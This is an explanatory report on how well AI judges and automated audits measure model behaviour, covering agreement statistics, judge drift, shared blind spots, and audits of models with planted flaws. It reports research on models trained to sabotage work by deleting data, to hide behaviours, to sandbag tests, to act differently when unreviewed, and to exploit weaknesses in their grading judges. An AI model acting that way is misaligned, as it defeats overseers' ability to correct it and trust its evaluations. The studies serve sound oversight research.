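Two graders who accepted 90% and 93.9% of items at random would both accept 84.5% of them and both reject 0.6%, so they would agree on 85.1% by chance. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851), or about 0.25. A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that accepts everything scores 0.

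A judge with the same raw agreement can be much better than this. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It caught nearly all of the 28% that people marked wrong, so its kappa works out at about 0.74.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it falls when the behaviour is rare even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 has a kappa of 0.78 if half of all transcripts contain the behaviour, but only 0.47 if 1.3% do. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, as its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. For rare misbehaviour, sensitivity and specificity are more informative than percentage agreement or kappa.

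### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest audit of this kind in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments by running 21 judges from nine providers on three public benchmarks. In each benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with recorded human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

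On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap this large on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. People could choose the first answer, the second or a tie, so random graders would agree about a third of the time if the three labels were equally common. An agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. At the same rate of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.51 means that Gemini agreed with people on roughly 67% of all comparisons. A developer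 who reads "85% agreement" should therefore ask which items the evaluators left out, as well as how much agreement to expect by chance.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can change a judge's rank by several places. But on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's 0.28 is a real failure to identify correct answers, even though it predicted which answers people would like about as well as its rivals did.

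Norman and colleagues also repeated the same comparisons and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable and had a milder form of the same order bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable without assessing either answer. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap on only 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

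None of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers, an older worry about AI judges. However, Norman and colleagues tried only one prompt and warn against generalizing from it.

They recommend a minimum protocol before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar statistic, next to raw agreement.
2. Present every pair in both orders and report the bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times.
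4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that order bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

A developer can run the whole protocol on public benchmarks, which keeps costs low but means a judge can pass without having graded any output from the target it will assess, or any transcript about sabotage or deception. The results also apply only to the judges as they were in spring 2026, with the built-in reasoning of several models switched off or restricted.

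### Whether the human grades are sound

All of these figures treat people's labels as the referent. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt this is safe, and SummEval, a popular benchmark of news summaries, shows why. Its human graders saw five summaries at a time and scored each for fluency from 1 to 5, using a short definition. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that compared judges' scores with theirs. One used its own definition of fluency and a three-point scale, another kept the original definition but also tried scores up to 100, and the third gave the judge no definition. In each case the judge's task differed somewhat from the graders', so neither a high nor a low correlation has a clear meaning.

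Sometimes researchers don't know how consistent their own labels are. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on tasks such as spotting harmful advice and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The best models matched the human labels closely, but one person had labelled all 534 items, so the study couldn't measure how often a second person would have agreed. The researchers also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the harmful text that the models were supposed to grade.

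A deeper difficulty is that careful people may disagree for good reasons. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when graders must choose one answer even though they consider two reasonable, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In an invented example, 60 of 100 online comments are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and the other 40 could reasonably be called either. Graders who must choose one label call all 40 harmless.

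- Judge A also calls the 40 harmless but gets 6 of the 60 clear cases wrong, so it matches people on 94 comments.
- Judge B calls the 40 toxic and gets all 60 clear cases right, so it matches people on 60.

The usual procedure would select judge A, even though A makes six indefensible errors and B makes none. B would also be better for a filter meant to remove anything a reasonable person might find toxic.

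Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in real online comments. The judge selected by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity. This is their most dramatic result and comes from one dataset, so the typical loss may be smaller. A simple remedy is to let graders mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to give them a "maybe" option. Guerdan and colleagues show that without such an option, it is generally impossible to work out from a grader's single choices how many answers they would have accepted. Reanalysis therefore can't repair old samples labelled this way, and corrections that rely on those samples have the same problem.

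### Where judges match people

If people disagree this much, an AI judge doesn't have to be perfect to replace one of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement between people in subjective domains.

Several benchmarks allow a direct comparison of AI judges with people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts. For *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated revised eligibility criteria on a scale from 0 to 4. *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers automatically written literature surveys, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The table gives kappas, which for *RECITE* are weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

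| Task | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, memorization | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *RECITE* | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.82 |

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%). With only ten pairs, the interval for the judge's rate runs from 54% to 80%, so the difference may be luck, but there is no sign that the judge was worse than an expert.

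Some comparisons make the judge look better than it is, because they set it against the average or majority of several people. Suppose three graders and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no cases. Any two graders agree on 68% of cases. The graders' majority is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74%. The judge appears to beat the graders, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *SteuerLLM* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for German tax law. Its three graders agreed poorly on 20 statements, while the judge's scores correlated well with the average human score on 59. This is good evidence that the judge picks up something the graders have in common, but it doesn't show that the judge grades better than they do.

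Agreement also depends on the form of the verdict. The judge in *RECITE* that did as well as a typical expert on the five-point scale had a kappa of only 0.29 when deciding whether a revision was acceptable. A developer who plans to count scores above a threshold, as *Bloom* does, therefore needs to measure agreement at that threshold.

A judge's average agreement with people over several criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers answers to users who show signs of psychosis. Three judges had kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, about the same as the best judge. By criterion, the majority vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 for whether the answer embellished to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help.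 Embellishment sounds close to delusional sycophancy, and a judge that is good at detecting missing referrals may be of little use for detecting that sycophancy.

*BenGER* (2026) found that, in German law, an AI judge's scores were on average almost identical to those of blind human reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini also passed a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert grader on solutions written by people, but it failed on solutions written by AI models. Its scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with the expert's on human solutions and 0.62 on AI ones. The study had too few reviewers to settle the matter, but the result is troubling because developers use judges to grade AI models, and agreement with experts on human-written text doesn't show that a judge is reliable for that purpose.

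### Models with planted flaws

Testing an audit on a model with a planted flaw avoids the argument about human grades, because the researchers know what they trained the model to do. The test usually covers the investigator and the judge together, since the judge can't flag behaviour that the investigator never provokes.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an automated investigator at Anthropic uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This task was harder than *Bloom*'s test with ten odd traits, because in that test the researchers told the system which trait to look for.

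Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model decided whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

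The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings for the target to continue as raw text, outside the chat format. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents, probably because continuing a text resembles how those models learned their flaw. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

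Some tools lowered the investigator's success rate. When the researchers gave it summaries of Petri transcripts, the rate fell to 30.9%, partly because the investigator pursued the concerns in the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. In one case, the summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the model's planted flaw, but the investigator misidentified it as sycophancy.

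Haiku 4.5 was a small model with a limited budget, so these rates are a lower bound on what better systems can do. Still, they show that an audit that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a model has none if the audit would have missed most planted flaws of a similar kind.

### False alarms

*AuditBench* can't show how often an audit flags a harmless model, because all 56 of its targets have a planted flaw. The investigator also gets ten guesses, and succeeds even if nine are wrong. There is reason to expect false alarms, because targets that the researchers had steered towards honesty often made false confessions of misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time on them.

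In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts in a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in the usual audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He identified all three and cleared both harmless models.

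The automated part alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, including ones in which a model said it wanted to sabotage the company. But the overall report left these transcripts out, and the average scores of two saboteurs were no higher than those of the harmless models, which also behaved somewhat erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The judge was therefore useful for choosing which transcripts a human should read, even though its average scores were nearly useless, which is a good reason to validate each context of use separately.

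The averages would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. That makes the automated audit look better for ordinary releases, but it also means that a serious fault could go unnoticed in a successor with many small ones.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. In a trial round, a human team with 40 working hours estimated the chances that the three harmless models were underperforming on purpose at 15%, 15% and 30%, so it raised no false alarms. The researchers note that this was fairly easy because the harmless models had no distracting oddities.

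None of the five harmless models caused a false alarm, which is encouraging but proves little. Even with the two contests pooled, zero out of five is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. People also made the final decision in both contests, so neither result measures the false-alarm rate of an AI judge working alone.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small part of a model in ways that are fairly easy to interpret, whereas a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' contest did not try to hide and sometimes stated their intentions.

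The opposite problem is a planted flaw that barely exists. Before using 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, which were built on Qwen3 14B, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* and found that only seven clearly showed their flaw. An audit that finds nothing in one of the other six has not really failed. Sheshadri and colleagues did confirm that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. Still, anyone who reports a detection rate should first show that the models have the planted flaws.

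Kane and colleagues also planted flaws in models that appear only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers. They tried ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour, and a judge found it equally often in the flawed models and clean ones. A better judge would not have helped, because the transcripts contained no usable difference between the two groups.

They had more success with further training, in which they briefly trained each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster this way. They also tried this on a natural flaw. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, which earlier researchers had discovered only through a large search for prompts. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the model reached 64%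 of the score it reached with all of them free. For two behaviours that the earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

This is some of the best evidence that a method developed on planted flaws can also work on natural ones. But it covers only a few natural behaviours, and the auditor has to name the behaviour in advance. Kane and colleagues also have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

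A model with a planted flaw is only similar to the real system, so even excellent results would support at most NASA's level 2 for validation. An audit that misses an obvious planted saboteur is not ready for use, but finding one is only the easiest version of the task, so developers learn more from failures than from successes.

### Validation without trusted labels

Some judgments have neither reliable human grades nor a planted answer. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test for this situation. It applies to labels such as whether a passage of financial news is positive, neutral or negative:

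1. A language model labels the passage.
2. The model writes a set of new passages that fit the label, with a similar topic, style and length.
3. Software measures how close in meaning the new passages are to the original.
4. The label passes if the original is about as close to them as another passage written from the same label would be.

Two preliminary checks guard against circular reasoning. When the model labels its own new passages, it must return the original label at least 90% of the time, and passages written for different labels must differ clearly in meaning.

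In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage on risks from a bank's annual report as negative. It then gave the same label to all 100 passages it had written to be negative, and the original narrowly passed the similarity test, scoring 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. The model also wrongly claimed that the passage discussed investments, but that label failed the test with a score of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.59. On a five-point scale, the label "mostly negative" failed for a news article because the model gave that label to only 7% of the passages it had written to fit it.

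Hansen then compared the test with human labels on two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. Where human annotators had all agreed, the model's labels matched theirs for 92% of sentences, and 82% passed the test. Where annotators had often disagreed, 65% matched and 68% passed. The model and the people differed on 36 sentences altogether, all of which people had labelled neutral, and many of the model's labels for them passed. Hansen suggests that the model had detected news people missed that could move a share price. That is plausible for some of the sentences, but the test can't show whether it is true, because it measures only whether the model labels and writes consistently.

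Hansen identifies one error that would escape every check. A model could swap positive and negative both when it labels passages and when it writes them. This is very unlikely for sentiment, but a milder version is easier to imagine for harmful behaviour. If a model doesn't count flattery as manipulation, it will label a flattering answer as harmless, and it may well include flattery when it writes harmless answers. Its labels and its writing would then agree because they share the same error.

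The method also needs a model that will write examples of what it detects, and Hansen notes that a model may recognize hate speech but refuse to produce it. The method is even less suited to questions of fact. A flawed proof can closely resemble correct ones, so similarity in meaning is almost useless for checking whether the proof holds. For a developer, the test is more useful for rejecting labels than for approving them. It can expose criteria that a judge applies inconsistently before anyone pays experts to grade the rest.

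## Experiments: judges facing newer, related or judge-trained models

An audit measures a judge's accuracy on the material in the audit. With the steel beam, a single number, the load, described the tested region. A judge's domain of validation has four parts:

- the questions or scenarios that the target faces;
- the responses it gives;
- the rubric;
- the version of the grading model.

A developer can try to keep three of these fixed between releases, but the responses change every time because they come from the new model being tested.

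### Stronger models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested what happens to a judge when the models it grades get better. They had nine open models attempt olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, 20 times each. Four weaker models solved roughly a quarter of the problems (17% to 26%), and five stronger ones solved nearly half (42% to 50%). Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer to one problem, and the judge had to pick the right one. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The test pairs for the weaker and stronger groups used the same problems, so harder problems can't explain any difference between the groups.

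The experiment used judges built from three base models with three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge imitates correct verdicts written by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts. The third method combines the two. Each judge trained on weaker models' answers and then graded new answers from both weaker and stronger models. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the accuracy of a new judge trained on stronger models' answers instead.

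| Judge | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers | Stronger models' answers, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
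| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

The old judges were less accurate on stronger models' answers in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. With 2,500 test pairs in each group, a drop of less than about 3 points in any one setting could be chance, but drops in all nine are unlikely to be. New judges were more accurate than the old ones on the stronger models' answers in every setting, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the weaker models' answers, they were about as accurate, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better.

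Giving the old judge some extra training on newer answers takes less computation than training a new judge. It also improved accuracy less on stronger models' answers, though Singh and colleagues describe it as a balanced way to adapt. The extra training gained 3.3 points for the Llama judge, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for new judges trained with the same method.

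These results are also relevant to most developers, who prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge instead of training one. Before any judge training, the three base models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers. Their average fall was about 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained models. The stronger models' answers therefore seem to have been harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes were less obvious. But eight of the nine new judges did better on stronger models' answers than on weaker ones, so the difficulty wasn't permanent.

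The effect was smaller outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions cover 14 fields, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points across all six settings tested. New judges gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

All of these judges were small, and a frontier model might lose less, or nothing, when it grades models of this size. The two groups also differ more clearly in strength than in age. Ministral 8B, in the weaker group, came out a month after two of the stronger models. A judge told that exactly one of two answers is right also has an easier task than one that must decide whether anything is wrong with a single transcript. The experiment gives no sensitivity or specificity, so a developer can't use its figures to correct a misbehaviour rate. It does support checking the judge again on each new target's outputs.

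### New questions and rewritten rubrics

Singh and colleagues also tested judges on new answers to problems from the judges' training data and on answers to unseen problems. In mathematics, accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost 4.6 points on average, somewhat more than they lost when judging stronger models' answers.

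The two losses can add up. The Mistral judge trained with both methods was right on 76.9% of weaker models' answers to familiar problems, 71.4% of their answers to new problems, and 65.2% of stronger models' answers to new problems. A developer who assumed the first figure held for a stronger model on new problems would overestimate the judge's accuracy by almost 12 points. A prompted judge could have a milder version of the same problem if its developer adjusted the prompt until it worked on the familiar problems, even though the judge wasn't trained on them.

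Changes to the rubric can move scores even when the grading model and the responses stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), which is about distinguishing changes in a judge from changes in the system it grades, treats a stricter scoring prompt as a change in the judge. Under the stricter prompt, the judge uses the same five-point scale but must reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Such an edit could lower a target's average without any change in the target's behaviour, though a developer might see it as a small clarification.

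Prompt wording can also change how judges rank in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that the graders' strictness ranking was stable across prompts for Portuguese essays but not for English ones. It recommends calibrating a judge on human grades with the exact rubric wording it will use.

### A new version of the judge

Developers often upgrade the judge when a better model becomes available, assuming that a more capable model grades better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this assumption with two families of judges on four sets of already graded answers. The judges were Qwen3 models in four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

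Comparing each judge with the next one up on the three sets of paired answers gave 18 comparisons. Only two showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the second smallest. On LLMBar, a set designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%.

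The larger and newer judges were less sensitive to the order of the two answers. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range, at 14.7%.

Failing to find an improvement does not show that two versions of a judge are interchangeable. Two judges that are each right on 80% of cases can disagree on up to 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different cases. Replacing one with the other would not change the measured accuracy but could change which transcripts people read.

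*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a case in which Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the reviewer of a fixed set of proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the original top 30% dropped out. A random selection would have replaced 70%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Even if the other 7% all scored higher, they would fill less than a quarter of the top 30%, so the rest depended on how ties were broken.

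Adjusting the threshold can't recover differences between proposals that the new judge scores the same. Lowering it would be enough if the new judge were only stricter, which is how people often explain such changes. This is one replacement in one model family, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but a developer can easily detect it by comparing the spread of scores before and after an upgrade.

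The effect of an upgrade can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied judges that decide how relevant a document is to a search query, and found no consistent evidence that newer versions were better. With one prompting method, Gemini Flash matched the reference labels most often at version 3.6 and then got worse in versions 3.7 and 3.8. With another, its accuracy rose from about 45% at version 2.5 to around 52% and stayed there. Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same company, improved fairly steadily. Results with one rubric may not hold with another, so the developer has to test a new grading model with the rubric it will use.

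A developer may be unable to keep using an old judge. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider withdrew access to one model version. The paper also found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by as much as 13% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, that would be about 1.2 points, enough to raise a 6 to a 7 and make an ordinary transcript count as misbehaviour under a threshold like the one in *Bloom*. Some of the shift may have come from other software on the provider's servers rather than from the model itself.

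The audit recommends specifying an exact model version where possible and having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of essays. Regrading only 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts. In a safety evaluation, the fixed set should include many transcripts near the threshold, where a small shift changes the verdict.

A fixed set can show that the judge has changed, but it can't show how well the judge handles a new target, because all the transcripts come from old ones. If the judge and the target change together, the developer should have both judges grade both targets. In this invented example, the figures are the share of transcripts flagged:

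| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old target | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| New target | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The measured rate of misbehaviour fell by a third, from 3.0% for the old target under the old judge to 2.0% for the new target under the new judge. The full table shows that almost all of this drop came from the change of judge, but it can't show which judge is right.

### Why related models miss the same faults

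Adding a second judge gives more protection only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The same is true of a judge and its target. If a target gives a wrong answer because of a falsehood it learned in training, a judge that learned the same falsehood will mark the answer as correct.

Suppose a target model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and gets 200 wrong. Two judges grade it by comparing its answers with their own, and each judge would also get 200 wrong. The first judge's mistakes are independent of the target's. The second judge is a closely related model that makes 120 of the same mistakes, choosing the same wrong option each time.

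| | Independent judge | Related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it catches | 187 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Right answers it accepts | 640 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 83% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Score it gives the target (true score: 80%) | 65% | 84% |

The two judges have almost the same overall accuracy, but the related one misses most of the wrong answers and gives the target a much higher score. The related judge could therefore rank the target above a better, unrelated model.

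Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this effect by having 9 judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. To measure how similar a judge was to a model it graded, the researchers gave both the same questions in multiple-choice form. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa, but its correction for chance depends on how accurate the two models are. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

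All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for the target's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. It was weakest for the four largest judges, at 0.35 to 0.45. In one example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had answered 41% correctly and Llama 3.1 70B had answered 51% correctly.

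These are correlations, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the free-text answers were, so some of the remaining effect could reflect real differences in quality. Judges also aren't always lenient toward models from their own family. In Fiedler's comparison, the Gemma judge rejected a quarter of an older Gemma model's correct reasoning. It is safer for a developer to measure how far a judge's mistakes overlap with the target's than to infer it from the models' names.

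Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued since 2025, choosing a judge from another company gives less protection with each new generation. This would be a particular problem when judging successor models, because the most capable judges would be the most likely to share the target's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues provide newer evidence on shared mistakes from tests of juries, in which several votes decide each case. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of five votes is right 94% of the time. To allow for shared mistakes, in their model some cases are easy for the judge and others are hard, so its votes on a case tend to be right or wrong together. The correlation between votes, ρ, measures this tendency. With a ρ of 0.7, the majority of five is right only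 80.7% of the time.

Repeated votes from MiniMax models on LLMBar correlated at 0.66 to 0.71, and those from Qwen3 models at 0.94 to 0.97. A formula that assumes independent votes typically missed the juries' accuracy by 8 to 9 points, while the formula that includes the correlation ρ was typically within 1 point. In the essay audit too, averaging repeated scores made a judge more stable but no more accurate.

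Juries that mixed judges from different families also did worse than they would have if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Wrong human labels may explain some of this, because every good judge will appear to make the same mistake on a mislabeled case. The judges also all used the same prompt, so a flaw in its wording would affect them all. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports that three judges agreed should also report how often they are wrong together, measured on cases with known answers.

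Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate before giving a verdict. A Qwen3 4B judge that debated with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate did not improve on the stronger judge. The software also recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement during debates could therefore come from a software error, which is a problem of verification rather than validation.

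### Favouring one's own family

A judge might also be more lenient when it is told that it is grading a related model. Anthropic tests for this by giving Claude transcripts that show unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user or acting without permission. The instructions sometimes attribute the same transcript to Claude and sometimes to another company's model, so any difference in the scores must come from the label or from chance.

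In the system card of September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to clearly favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. The bias was 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Earlier results were also mostly small. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

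A bias of only 0.1 points is good evidence that deliberate favouritism was not a serious problem in the Claude models tested. A bias that small matters little when a judge sorts transcripts for people to read. It could matter when comparing two models with nearly equal average scores, but only if the judge knows or guesses which model produced each transcript. Developers can reduce this risk by removing model names.

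The test can't detect shared blind spots. If both judge and target treat leaving out an inconvenient fact as acceptable, the judge will give the transcript the same mild score under either label, and the measured bias will be zero. Shared values could have the same effect. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had two judges grade Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 judged favorably some of the conduct that GPT-5.6 Sol marked down. Removing the model's name wouldn't have resolved that disagreement. Someone has to decide which judge was right, or whether the rubric allowed both readings.

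### Models trained to please a judge

Developers also use judges to train models. The model gives many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can raise scores without raising quality, because training also favors answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount. Among 1,000 answers, the one with the highest score will typically be 4.6 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality. Half of that lead, 2.3 units, is real quality, and half is error in the answer's favour. The selected answer in this example is still much better than average. But if some poor answers get very high scores, and training can lead a model to produce them, the score can keep rising while quality falls.

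In a controlled experiment reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the small judges to train three other models, and the reference judge scored those models' responses to 1,000 separate test prompts.

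When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most of the models they trained eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a detailed rubric for each prompt prevented it.

The judge with rubrics had an agreement of 0.90 with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, using a statistic similar to kappa, so ordinary validation would not have predicted that the models it trained would get worse by the reference judge's standard. Two judges that did reason before scoring, but had been trained differently from each other, both had an agreement of 0.86 with the reference judge. Models trained by the first got high scores from the reference judge, while models trained by the second got high scores only from their own judge.

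The apparent success was also a failure. The researchers read 100 answers from one of the models that the reference judge scored highly, and found that it consistently exploited weaknesses in the judges instead of doing what users had asked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, but it still didn't detect this. The same model also beat its baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

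Keeping the evaluation judge out of training may not be enough if it shares weaknesses with the training judge. The experiment doesn't show how often judges from different companies share weaknesses, since OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1. The other two trained models did much worse on the outside benchmark. All three were small, and the researchers trained them with a judge's score as the only reward, whereas a developer might combine several rewards and stop training earlier.

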